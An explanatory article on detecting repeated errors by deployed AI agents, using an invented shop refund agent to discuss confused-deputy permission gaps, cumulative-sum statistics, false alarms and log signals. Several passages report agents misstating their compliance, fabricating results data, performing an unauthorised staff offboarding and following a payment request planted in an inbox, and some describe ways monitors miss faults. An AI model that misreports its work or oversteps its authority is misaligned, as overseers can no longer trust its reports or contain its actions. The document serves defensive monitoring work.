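# Monitoring deployed AI agents for repeated errors

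## How an agent comes to repeat a wrong action

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools instead of only writing text. Companies connect agents to their order systems and payment services so that the agents can issue refunds, change bookings and update customer records, using either their own permissions or a user's. Monitoring means watching deployed agents so that someone can stop them when they go wrong. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes real-time monitoring as automated systems that track an agent's behaviour as it happens, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or call in a person.

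An agent can repeat an error every time the same circumstances recur because it has a permission it should not have, or because it has learned a wrong step in a procedure. Each transaction looks valid, but the repeated error costs more than a single bad refund, which is a small loss.

### One refund, from request to record

In an invented example, an online shop runs a refund agent that handles 10,000 requests a day, or about 417 an hour. A customer asks to return a tablet for a refund. Her message is the task, and everything the agent does from receiving it to closing it is one run. The agent looks up the customer, the order and then the return policy, and each of these requests to a piece of software is a tool call. It then calls the refund tool with an order number, an amount and a destination for the money. Before paying, the payment service makes a permission check, which confirms that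 the credential attached to the call belongs to a caller who may issue refunds and that the call has the right form. The payment goes through and the agent replies to the customer. The completed refund is one transaction, made up of several tool calls. Logging software keeps a trace, the time-ordered record of inputs, tool calls, parameters, results and errors.

An agent's action can be wrong in only one small detail. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a run from a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks in which a customer wants to return a tablet for $989.70 and asks for the refund on a Mastercard. The customer had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on file. The model agreed to the Mastercard anyway and composed the refund call. The call passed the general checks because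 the customer owned the order, the order had arrived, and the Mastercard was on the customer's profile. A further rule, which Uddin and colleagues had placed outside the model, compared the refund's destination with the order's payment history and stopped the payment. A condition like this, which every correct transaction must meet regardless of what usually happens, is called an invariant.

The hypothetical refund agent works without that rule, so it sends the money to whichever card the customer names. Because 1% of its customers name a card that the policy does not allow, it makes 100 wrong refunds a day.

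### Loops and cross-transaction repetition

An agent is in a loop when it repeats the same failing action within a single run, as when the payment service returns an error and the refund agent sends the same call forty times. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* reports a test in which Vals AI asked six AI assistants to recover the price of a cancelled train journey after the claim deadline had passed. All six wrote to the passenger's bank to ask for a chargeback, a reversal of the card payment. They sent 152 messages between them without opening one dispute, and much of the correspondence concerned an identity check that they could not complete while the simulated customer was unavailable. Vals AI ran each model only once and had instructed it to keep trying anything it could think of, so the count is poor evidence of how often agents loop without such an instruction.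 Loops like these are fairly easy to see because near-identical calls and failures pile up in one trace and the run goes on too long.

Each of the hundred misdirected refunds occurs in a separate run. This is cross-transaction repetition, in which an agent takes the same wrong action once in each of many runs. Every trace has the usual length and contains no error message. The customers are happy because they got the card they asked for.

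In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk where a wrong transaction can differ very little from a right one. The desk's written procedure requires an eligibility check before any refund, but the refund tool, like a real payment interface, pays whether or not the agent has made the check. When the agent skips the check on an order that happens to qualify for a full refund, the amount is still correct and the reply to the customer is identical. A language model that read only the request and the reply flagged these runs exactly as often as the clean runs Mohammadi had altered to make them.

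The agent's closing report is also unreliable. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents follow long workplace rulebooks, found that in nearly every failed run the agent ended by confidently stating that it had complied, often citing the sections it had broken.

Detecting an error repeated across transactions therefore requires comparing their traces. A person or program has to compare the refunds to notice that a hundred of them sent money somewhere other than its original source. The comparison also needs a standard. Many monitors use a baseline, a record of the agent's usual behaviour, which works well for detecting a fault that begins after the agent has been running normally. If the refund agent has misdirected money since launch, the baseline already contains the fault, so a hundred wrong refunds a day will not stand out as unusual.

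### One fault, many runs

All 10,000 daily runs share one model, one prompt (the shop's standing instructions for the agent) and one set of permissions. A fault in any of these can therefore cause the same error whenever the kind of request that triggers it comes in.

Some agents also have a memory that is shared across runs. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from stored experience, describes an agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and starts giving them to customers who signed for their goods. In another scenario, an agent infers from a history of small refunds that low-value claims need no investigation. Both scenarios are constructed, but they illustrate the mechanism. Each remembered refund may have been right, but the agent generalizes from them wrongly, and every later run that draws on the same memory can then apply that generalization.

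An agent can make the same error in every trial of a task. In one *HANDBOOK.md* task, the agent receives an authoritative-sounding request to remove a staff member, which it should hold and escalate. In every trial examined, GPT-5.5 instead carried out the whole offboarding. It revoked the person's access, requested final pay and announced the departure on Slack.

Often an agent makes an error on only some attempts. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models the same tasks five times each, with random sampling switched off where the provider allowed it, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Many were also sensitive to rewording of the request. On the customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in company settings,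 includes a data-export task in which no prompt mentions the condition that makes the export improper, and 11 of 36 runs ended in harm. On a different task, where the prompt did name the necessary check, 15 of 36 runs ended in harm. For the shop, an intermittent fault means fewer wrong refunds but is harder to investigate, because an engineer who replays a suspicious request may well see the agent handle it correctly.

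A team of human clerks would spread the same risk differently. Suppose twenty clerks each handle 500 requests a day, including five of the awkward card requests, and each has an independent 5% chance of misreading the refund rule. On average, one clerk misreads it and the shop makes five bad refunds a day. An agent with the same 5% chance also averages five, but it has a 95% chance of making none and a 5% chance of making a hundred. The clerks would make a hundred only if all twenty misread the rule, which has a probability of 0.05 to the twentieth power, or about 1 in 10²⁶.

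Real clerks are less independent than this, since they may share a bad manual or a bad trainer. Still, when one clerk makes a mistake, the others usually don't, so a customer may get one answer on Monday and another on Thursday, and somebody asks why. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) argues that when lenders or employers rely on the same underlying model and their errors are correlated, applying elsewhere protects people far less than it would if the errors were independent. Similarly, a customer who writes to the refund agent a second time gets the same agent, and may well get the same wrong answer.

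Using a model from another company to review the first helps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Forecasting differs from handling refunds, and a few of the answers may have been in the training data. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

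### Why the permission check passes every time

The payment service checks each of the hundred wrong refunds and lets it through, even though the check is working properly. Computer security has long called this situation the confused deputy, in which a program with privileges acts for someone who lacks them. The standard case comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at a computer time-sharing company. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data was lost.

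Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's, and could not keep them apart. He also noted that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) restates the confused deputy problem for agents. Let R be the set of (party, resource) pairs in which the party is permitted to access the resource. A confused deputy arises when (user, resource) is not in R, (agent, resource) is in R, and the agent accesses the resource on the user's behalf. For example, an employee who may not open the salary database gets the salaries by asking an agent that may open it. In the shop, the customer has no right to send the shop's money to a card of her choosing, but the agent can send it, and the payment service receives the request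 only from the agent.

Language models fall into this role easily because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes, their training does not generally teach them to question the authority of whoever gives them an instruction. Chains of agents make the problem worse. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarize invoices in an inbox. One message contains planted text requesting a payment, and the agent forwards the request to a finance agent without passing on the task's read-only limit. The service at the end of the chain receives a valid credential and pays, because it can establish who is calling but not whether the call exceeds what the user delegated.

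*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited three widely available agent toolkits and found this gap in all of them. All three controlled by default which tools an agent could use, but none checked whether a particular amount or recipient was allowed.

Adding more checks on individual steps may not stop an agent from repeating a wrong action. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) points out that a workflow can pass every individual check and still break the policy, because a check that examines only the current step cannot detect a violation that depends on earlier ones. For example, a limit of $100 per refund would not stop an agent from issuing ten $90 refunds to the same person.

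Human staff used to do some of this checking, though no one had written it down. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* argues that much real-world authorization never existed as software and depended on the judgment of whoever handled a request before it reached the system. A clerk who gets a third request in one morning to send money to an unfamiliar card will probably mention it to a supervisor. The shop's procedure doesn't require this, so nobody thinks to build an equivalent check when an agent replaces the clerk, and the payment service still operates as if a sensible person had reviewed the request.

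### From the first wrong action to the halt

A failure of this kind has four events whose times are worth recording: the first wrong action, the first visible signal, the alert, and the halt. The first visible signal is the earliest evidence from which someone could have noticed the error. The alert comes when a monitor or a person notices it, and the halt comes when someone or something stops the agent. Detection delay is the time, or the number of transactions, from the first wrong action to the first alert. Exposure is the number of wrong actions the agent completes before the halt.

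A company can hold the data that reveals an agent's error and still learn of the error from a customer. View from the Wing's *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026) relays one passenger's complaint that the airline's AI assistant had confirmed her return flight as still booked, while the refund record listed both flights and the return of all her miles. The airline's own data contained the contradiction, but on this account the passenger raised it.

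Controls act at different points on this timeline. An inline check must pass before an action takes effect, so it can prevent the wrong refund. Asynchronous monitoring reviews traces after the actions have taken effect, so some exposure always remains. A circuit breaker automatically halts the agent or withdraws its credentials when a limit is crossed, which shortens the time between alert and halt. Timing matters more for refunds than for draft emails because refunds are financial transactions, which Partnership on AI classes as irreversible.

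If traffic and the error rate hold steady, exposure is a simple product:

exposure = transactions per hour × share that are wrong × hours until the halt

For the refund agent, 417 requests an hour at 1% wrong comes to a little over four wrong refunds an hour.

| Halt after | Requests handled | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 417 | about 4 |
| One day | 10,000 | 100 |
| Six weeks | 420,000 | 4,200 |

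According to Stack Overflow, attackers kept taking over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant for about six weeks.

The share of cases the agent gets wrong is how often the trigger occurs multiplied by how often the fault then occurs. If 2% of cases are requests for a refund to a disallowed card, and the agent mishandles half of them, the share is the same 1%. The share may also rise over time. If people hear that the shop will refund to any card, more of them will ask, and the formula will give too low a result with the initial share.

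An agent can keep repeating an error until it is stopped, so an alert alone prevents nothing. Suppose a monitor raises an alert on a Friday evening, two hours after the first wrong refund, and a member of staff reads it fourteen hours later and withdraws the agent's credential. About 8 wrong refunds precede the alert and 58 follow it. A circuit breaker that stopped the agent when the alert was raised would have prevented the 58. The first 8 are harder to prevent by monitoring alone, because after one hour the monitor has only about four wrong refunds among 417 to analyze, and a statistical test is needed to determine whether that is enough to distinguish a fault from ordinary noise.

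## How soon statistics can detect a repeated error

Suppose that the fault raised the refund agent's rate of wrong refunds from 0.1% to 1%. The old rate was not zero because even a sound agent occasionally misreads a request. At that rate the agent made an average of 0.4 wrong refunds an hour, and chance alone would produce four or more in an hour about once in 1,100 hours, or every six or seven weeks. The four wrong refunds in the faulty agent's first hour are therefore good evidence of a fault, provided that someone knows at once which refunds are wrong. That is a generous assumption, and detection takes considerably longer without it.

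A simple monitor could raise an alarm after any hour with four wrong refunds. Quality-control engineers have used such rules since the 1930s. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a chapter of Basseville and Nikiforov's standard textbook, describes them as Shewhart charts, which test each fixed-size batch separately. Because these charts ignore earlier batches, an agent that made exactly three wrong refunds every hour, seven times its normal rate, would never set off the alarm.

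### Page's cumulative sum test

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test that carries the evidence forward from one observation to the next. After each refund, the monitor computes how much more likely that outcome is at an error rate of 1% than at 0.1%. A wrong refund is ten times as likely (0.01 / 0.001), while a correct one is very slightly less likely (0.99 / 0.999). The monitor takes the natural logarithm of this ratio, so that evidence from successive refunds simply adds up, and puts it into a running sum:

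Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ), starting from W₀ = 0

Here Zₙ is the logarithm for refund number n and Wₙ is the sum after that refund. A wrong refund adds ln(10) = 2.303 and a correct one subtracts about 0.009. The alarm goes off when the sum reaches a threshold.

One wrong refund outweighs about 254 correct ones. At the normal rate errors come roughly a thousand refunds apart, so the sum usually falls back to zero between them. At 1% they come a hundred apart, and each adds more than the correct refunds in between take away. The mean gain per transaction is then

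0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.009 = 0.0141

whereas a sound agent would lose 0.0067 per transaction if the sum could go below zero. The floor at zero matters a great deal. Without it, a single normal day would push the sum down by 67, and a fault that began the next morning would need eleven and a half hours just to bring it back to where it started.

### False alarms against delay

Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains how to choose the threshold. With a threshold of ln γ, a sound agent completes at least γ transactions on average before a false alarm. Page's test is equivalent to starting a new test at every transaction and raising the alarm as soon as any of them reaches the threshold. While the agent is sound, each new test has at most a 1 in γ chance of ever doing so.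 Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, showed that starting such a test at every observation makes the average wait for a false alarm at least γ observations. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) generalizes this method by replacing the tests with confidence intervals that stay valid however often someone checks them.

For the shop, a threshold of ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 means at least a million transactions between false alarms on average, which is a hundred days of traffic.

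Lorden measured delay pessimistically. He took the average wait after the change, and then assumed the least helpful moment for the change and the least helpful history before it. For Page's test, that means a sum standing at zero when the fault begins. When false alarms are rare, the delay comes to approximately

delay ≈ ln γ / I

where I is the mean gain per transaction once the fault is present. For the refund agent this is 13.8 / 0.0141, or about 980 transactions. The alarm comes after 2.4 hours and about ten wrong refunds. Lorden also proved that, in the limit of very rare false alarms, no other test with the same false-alarm limit has a shorter worst-case delay. *Beyond boundaries* credits Moustakides with the exact version of the result in 1986, for any γ.

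Because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of γ, making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only about 160 transactions, or 24 minutes, during which one or two more wrong refunds go out. A shop that tolerated a false alarm every day would detect the fault after 1.6 hours instead of 2.4, which hardly seems worth the extra false alarms.

These are averages, and an individual delay can easily be 50% shorter or longer. They are also close to the best any monitor could achieve, because the test is given both error rates in advance and an immediate verdict on every refund. Detectors that have to learn what an error looks like are much slower. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applied Lorden's bound to detecting when a language model starts producing made-up content in the middle of an answer. The bound was about 1.3 tokens (word fragments) at a 1% false-alarm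 rate, while the study's learned version of Page's test took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught. A similar gap would increase the refund agent's delay from 2.4 hours to about a day.

### Sampling and late confirmation

Checking every transaction costs money, and some monitoring products are designed to score only a sample. The test still needs about 980 checked refunds to reach its threshold. If the shop checks 1% of its traffic, or a hundred refunds a day, reaching that number takes about ten days. In that time the agent makes about 980 wrong refunds.

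That comparison slightly overstates sampling's disadvantage, because a million checked refunds now take 27 years to accumulate, and one false alarm in that time is rarer than a shop needs. If the shop goes back to one false alarm per hundred days, the threshold drops to ln(10,000) = 9.2. Detection still takes six and a half days, and the agent makes about 650 wrong refunds in that time.

The saving may be small, too. In *Who Drifted*, a study of monitoring products that language models grade, Li (2026) priced a strong model's verdict on one item of about 600 tokens at $0.00156. At that price, the shop could have all 10,000 refunds graded for about $16 a day. A full agent trace is much longer, so the real bill might be ten times as high or more, but a few careless refunds would still cost the shop as much.

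A shop that can't check every refund all the time can vary its sampling rate. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) proposed sampling at a constant rate until the cumulative sum gives a warning, then collecting data as fast as possible until the warning clears or someone stops the process. Suppose the shop samples 1% of refunds until the sum reaches 4.6, a third of the way to the threshold, and then checks every refund. The first stage takes a little over three days and the second under two hours, so the agent makes about 330 wrong refunds instead of 980. After a false warning, the shop would check about 700 extra refunds before the sum returned to zero.

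Li tested a similar, more recent scheme that becomes more likely to consult the expensive model as evidence accumulates. It cost 21% to 28% as much as grading everything, but it was slower to detect a fault. For the smallest changes, it did no better than sampling at a fixed rate.

Late confirmation delays detection even when every refund is checked. Suppose the shop learns which refunds were wrong only three days later, when its accounts department matches payments against orders. The test still needs 980 transactions, but each result arrives three days late, and the agent makes 300 more wrong refunds in that time. A better statistical test could prevent at most a few of the first ten wrong refunds.

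| What the shop checks | Time to alarm | Wrong refunds by then |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund, verdict at once | 2.4 hours | 10 |
| Every refund, verdict after three days | 3.1 days | 310 |
| 1% until a warning, then every refund | 3.3 days | 330 |
| 1% of refunds, verdict at once | 10 days | 980 |

One way to shorten the wait is to have a model judge each transaction immediately and use a few human verdicts to correct for the model's mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this on a small question-answering model, giving it harder questions partway through to lower its accuracy. Adding the model-made labels significantly reduced the average time to alarm, and the false-alarm rate stayed below its target of 15%. Whether this would work for refunds depends on what information the judging model gets. Mohammadi's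 judge missed skipped checks because it read only the request and the reply, and faster verdicts from a judge like that would be useless.

### Why most alerts are false

In practice the shop would probably have a detector that examines each run and flags suspicious ones, with some mistakes in both directions. Suppose it catches 90% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones, which sounds respectable. On a normal day, 10 of the 10,000 runs are faulty:

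- faulty runs flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- sound runs flagged: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Staff receive about 209 alerts, of which 9 (4%) point to real errors.

This is the base-rate problem: when faults are rare, even a small error rate on the many sound cases produces enough false alarms to outnumber the true detections. Axelsson worked it out for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He considered a hypothetical installation that produced a million log records a day, about twenty of which came from two break-ins. Even if a detector caught all twenty, its false-alarm rate would have to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false-alarm rate, catching 70% of the break-in records instead of 100% lowered the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%. Likewise, halving the refund agent's false positives would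 help staff far more than catching the tenth faulty run.

Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. Staff would probably stop reading the refund agent's alerts, since 96% of them would be false.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a waiting-time policy instead of an immediate response to each signal, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them makes the detector pointless. Waiting clearly helps with a repeated error, because the next few hours supply more examples of it.

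The daily count of alerts can reveal the refund fault even though individual alerts are nearly useless as evidence. When the fault begins, faulty runs go from 10 a day to 100, and alerts rise from about 209 a day to 288. That increase is more than five times the normal day-to-day variation, although each alert is not much more convincing than before. If the shop runs Page's test on the alerts, treating each run as flagged or not flagged, the mean gain per transaction falls to 0.0014 and the delay rises to about 10,000 transactions. The test can therefore detect the fault in about a day, after a hundred wrong refunds.

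### Pooling alerts and runs

Grouping alerts that share an action or a parameter improves on the raw count. Suppose the ten faulty runs on an ordinary day all have one cause, and the monitor sorts alerts into fifty groups by tool and parameter, such as "refund tool, destination not the original card". If the 200 false alerts are spread evenly, each group gets four a day. The group that contains the fault gets about thirteen, nine of them real. False alerts alone would give any of the fifty groups thirteen or more only about once in ten weeks. Staff can then review the thirteen alerts in that group, most of them real, instead of all 209.

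In practice, false alerts will not be evenly distributed across groups. A detector that tends to flag refunds above $500 will fill a group with correct refunds, although a reviewer can dismiss them together. The choice of grouping matters more, because grouping by customer would spread the misdirected refunds across a hundred customers with one alert each.

Averaging over all topics can hide a fall in quality on one of them. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell on only one topic, and only in a respect that the cheap grading model could not recognize. A monitor that averaged over all topics never detected the fall, whether it sent 10%, 20% or 30% of items to the stronger model, but one that kept a separate tally for each topic detected it at the same rates.

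Pooling also helps when the evidence in each run is weak. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, derived the smallest fall in accuracy that a monitor can reliably detect from a moving window of W turns, pooled over m conversations:

smallest detectable fall = (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √(mW)

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong outcome before and after the fall, and the z terms are values from the normal distribution set by the tolerated false-alarm rate and the desired chance of detection. Because the denominator contains a square root, the smallest detectable fall shrinks more slowly than the number of conversations grows. For a model that is normally right 80% of the time, with a window of 20 turns, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, detecting a fall of 24 percentage points takes one conversation, a fall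 of 10 points takes six, and a fall of 5 points takes eighteen.

The detectors that Şenol simulated needed drops about twice as large. A single conversation of 100 turns was enough to detect only a drop of around 50 points. A monitor that judges each run separately is therefore likely to miss smaller drops, especially in the refund agent's runs, which are far shorter than 100 turns.

### Changes of unknown size, and many metrics

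Page's test compares the normal error rate with a faulty rate, which the shop has to choose without knowing how bad a fault will be. Suppose it chooses 1%, and a milder fault raises the rate to only 0.3%, or from ten wrong refunds a day to thirty. The sum still tends to fall, because errors add more to it than correct refunds subtract only when the error rate is above about 0.39%. The alarm goes off only when errors happen to bunch together, which takes several days on average. A test set for 0.3% would catch the same fault in just over a day.

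Tuning the test to the smaller rise adds little delay if the fault turns out to be large. If the actual rate is 1%, a test tuned to 0.3% raises the alarm after 3.7 hours and 15 wrong refunds, compared with 2.4 hours and ten wrong refunds for one tuned to 1%. A shop should therefore tune for the smallest increase it would want to know about. Lorden's own solution was to compute the sum for a range of possible rates and use whichever gives the most evidence. For a wide class of distributions, the delay is then, to a first approximation, the same as if the rate were known beforehand.

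A test set to detect a change in the wrong direction is worse than one set for the wrong size of change. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses the yes-or-no version of Page's test to decide when an agent should discard a stored shortcut, cites earlier work noting that a badly specified test can take longer to detect a real change than to raise a false alarm. This could easily happen with the refund agent if the shop monitors complaints. Customers who get their money on the card of their choice will complain less than usual, so the sum will stay lower than it did before the fault. Şenol observed something similar in GPT-4o-mini, whose repeated answers became more alike as its accuracy collapsed. A monitor that checked only for more erratic answers would have missed the collapse.

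Engineers may want to watch hundreds of metrics because they don't know which one a fault will affect. If the shop runs 500 tests, each with one false alarm per million transactions, together they give one every 2,000 transactions, or five a day. Raising every threshold to ln(500 million) = 20 restores the original overall rate. Li's monitor makes the same correction, scaling its alarm threshold by the number of combinations of topic and grading criterion. The added delay is again modest. For a metric that records the refund errors directly, detection takes about 1,420 transactions instead of 980, by which time there have been about 14 wrong refunds.

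Repeated testing of a single metric creates the same problem, but engineers notice it less. Li examined what he calls the industry default, in which the monitor reruns a standard significance test at the 5% level on a rolling window whenever a new observation arrives. It raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. The 5% error rate applies to a single test, and a monitor that tests after every refund runs 10,000 tests a day.

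### Changes in legitimate traffic

The guarantee of a million transactions between false alarms holds only if the normal error rate is known and stable and errors occur independently. Deployed agents are unlikely to satisfy either condition for long. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* for running change detection on deployed language models, but notes that requests, users, retrieved documents and tools all shift without any fault. Interactions also depend on one another, as when a user reacts to an earlier answer. If a customer returns seven items in seven separate messages and the agent misreads them all for the same reason, the errors from that one customer are enough to push the sum past 13.8.

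A busy season can set off the alarm even when the agent is making no more errors than before. Suppose that after Christmas people return gifts that somebody else paid for, and the detector's false positives rise from 2% of sound runs to 2.8%. Alerts go up to about 288 a day, the same number that the refund fault produces, and Page's test raises the alarm within about a day. The alarm is correct in that the stream of alerts has changed, but the shop can't determine the cause from the statistics.

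*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) makes the related objection that classical methods usually require a known or mathematically simple description of normal data, which is impractical for the free text in language model inputs and outputs. Newer methods relax some of these requirements, but their assumptions about the data can still fail. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed streams from real forecasting systems through detectors with a theoretical limit on false alarms, and the detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold. The study recommends publishing raw alarm counts on clean data alongside any such guarantee. For the shop, this means counting the alarms the monitor raises over a few weeks of traffic that staff have checked by hand.

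Scores may also fall because the grading model's provider has updated it, even though the agent is the same. To detect this, Li keeps a fixed set of items that people have already graded and has the current grading model grade them again at regular intervals. The agent's behaviour can't affect those scores, so any change in them must come from the grader. In all 60 trials with a real version change, this method identified the grader as the cause.

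Another response to shifting traffic is to keep updating the baseline, so that January's returns count as normal by February. But a fault that grows slowly enough will also come to count as normal. Axelsson described how an attacker can exploit this by gradually training an anomaly detector to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary.

### A fault present from launch

If the refund agent has misdirected money since its first day, a monitor that learns its baseline from the first month of traffic will treat the 1% error rate as normal. In Lorden's formula, the mean gain I measures how far the faulty behaviour differs from the baseline. When the two are identical, I is zero and the detection delay, ln γ / I, is infinite for any threshold. More data, full coverage and quicker confirmation do not help, because they only show more precisely that the agent is behaving as usual.

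Şenol ran into this problem when he gave three models 100-turn conversations in which they had to keep track of a budget or a stock of goods, with the full conversation in view. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. The fall began at the first turn, before any detector had a baseline, and it also occurred in the conversations that were supposed to define normal behaviour. In most configurations, no threshold on accuracy itself kept false alarms to the 5% target. Stronger models were available and might stay accurate for longer, but a detector would have the same difficulty whenever the decline starts before the baseline is complete.

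A common precaution is to build the baseline only from healthy runs. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), for instance, describes an agent monitor that uses Page's test and learns only from such runs. This works if somebody has confirmed that the runs are healthy. For the refund agent, a lack of error messages and complaints would not be enough to confirm that.

Page's test doesn't need a learned baseline, however. The shop can decide to tolerate one wrong refund in a thousand and enter 0.1% as the normal rate, whatever the agent has been doing. Lorden's worst case includes a change before the first observation, so the test would detect an error present at launch after about 980 transactions, on the agent's first morning. But the test then needs a verdict on each refund that doesn't come from the agent's own history. That verdict can come from a person who compares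 the payment with the shop's policy, or from an invariant, such as the shop's rule on where refunds may go.

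## Signals in agent logs

Page's test requires a judgment of whether each refund was correct, and few shops would pay staff to check all 10,000. A monitor can instead search the logs for patterns that tend to accompany errors. The table lists eleven such signals, each with the log fields needed to detect it and an innocent event that could also trigger it.

| Signal | What the monitor looks for | Log fields needed | Innocent cause |
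|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated or alternating actions | The same call, or two calls in alternation, many times in one run | Run ID, order of calls, tool, parameters | Checking on a payment that is still pending |
| Tool error rate | Failed results divided by all results | Status of each result | An outage at the payment service |
| Retries that ignore the error | A next call that does not fit the error message | Error code and text, next call | A temporary fault, where repeating the call is right |
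| Steps without new information | Several calls in a row that return nothing new | Results, or a fingerprint of each | Rereading an order just before paying |
| Privileged action on unrelated accounts | One rarely needed action on many accounts with nothing in common | Tool, account, person asking | A product recall |
| Recurring parameter value | One card or email address where each transaction should have its own | Parameter values, account | A family that shares a card |
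| Denial, then another route | A refusal, then a different call with the same effect | Refusal and reason, order, later calls | Two separate refunds for the same amount |
| Growth in permissions used | Tools, records or amounts outside the approved list | Credential, tool, record type, amount | A new feature that nobody added to the list |
| Reversals | Staff or banks undoing the agent's transactions | Transaction ID in trace and ledger | Customers changing their minds |
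| Complaints | Customers objecting to completed transactions | Complaint, transaction ID | A slow bank |
| Failed reconciliation | Payments that do not match orders | Payment ledger, order records | A payment that posts a day late |

Ordinary logs may lack the most important fields. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends logging the number of tokens in each model request, but makes the message history opt-in. That history contains the parameters of tool calls. A shop that never opted in could see from its traces how long each refund conversation was, but not which account the agent sent each refund to.

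### Inside a single run

A monitor finds loops by reducing each tool call to a signature, such as the tool's name and main parameters, and counting repeats. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) also uses detectors for repeating sequences and for roughly similar stretches of behaviour, since an agent can vary its calls slightly and still make no progress. *Tool-loop detection*, part of the documentation for the widely used agent OpenClaw, describes rules for repeated calls and for polling, in which the agent keeps checking whether something has finished. The default thresholds are 10 repeats for a warning, 20 for a critical alert and 30 for a circuit breaker, which should stop a refund agent from sending the same failing call forty times. However, the feature is off by default, and the documentation warns that strict settings can block legitimate repeats.

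Whether a retry is a bad sign depends on the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of error. After a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the call if doing so is safe. If the error message names a value to correct, the agent should correct it and call again. If the service refuses permission, the agent should stop and tell the user. An ambiguous error, such as a missing file, has no single right response.

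Woo and colleagues tested open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, and many responded badly to errors. When the error arrived as a tool result, as it usually does, five of the six models in the first study retried the call after a temporary fault at most 37% of the time. In a small test with a coding agent, two models sent averages of 7.7 and 3.8 requests per run to a data service that refused access, and in five of the twelve runs the agent wrote a results file with made-up data. When the software running the model added a message explaining that retrying would not help, the agent made one request and reported the problem in all twelve runs. Larger models may do better without the message.

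Retrying a payment after a timeout can issue it twice, because the first attempt may have succeeded. If the refund agent repeats a call after a timeout, the monitor should check the payment ledger for two refunds on the same order.

*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these signals together. (This is not the Li who wrote *Who Drifted*.) In the system it monitored, one agent directed two others, which searched for information and ran code. The system attempted 165 research questions from the GAIA benchmark. The monitor computed the tool error rate as failed results divided by all results, and counted repeated signatures and alternating pairs (ABAB). It also checked whether each step produced a new source or fact, and treated a streak of steps without one as stagnation.

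The monitor issued a warning in 56 of the 67 runs that ended without a usable answer and in 27 of the 98 that produced one. In one of those 27, a third of the tool results were errors, yet the agent recovered and gave an answer that its evidence supported fairly well. Having any warning correlated more strongly with failure (0.55) than the tool error rate alone did (0.39). The warnings also came fairly early. On average, failed runs that received one used 58% of their tokens after it. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using warnings to redirect an agent or trigger a closer check, not to stop it automatically.

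In this study, an answer counted as usable if the system itself had marked it as usable. When a grading model checked 30 of these answers against the benchmark, only 12 were correct. The signals are better at finding runs that waste effort than runs that finish cleanly with a wrong result.

The misdirected refunds are of the second kind. Each run contains one refund call, no errors, no retries, and a few lookups that each return something new. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found the same pattern in a simulated airline's customer service, where 78% of a small model's failures left the booking records wrong without any tool returning an error. Tools can also give an agent bad data without an error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injected four kinds of tool fault, including one that corrupted a value but left the result well formed and marked as successful.

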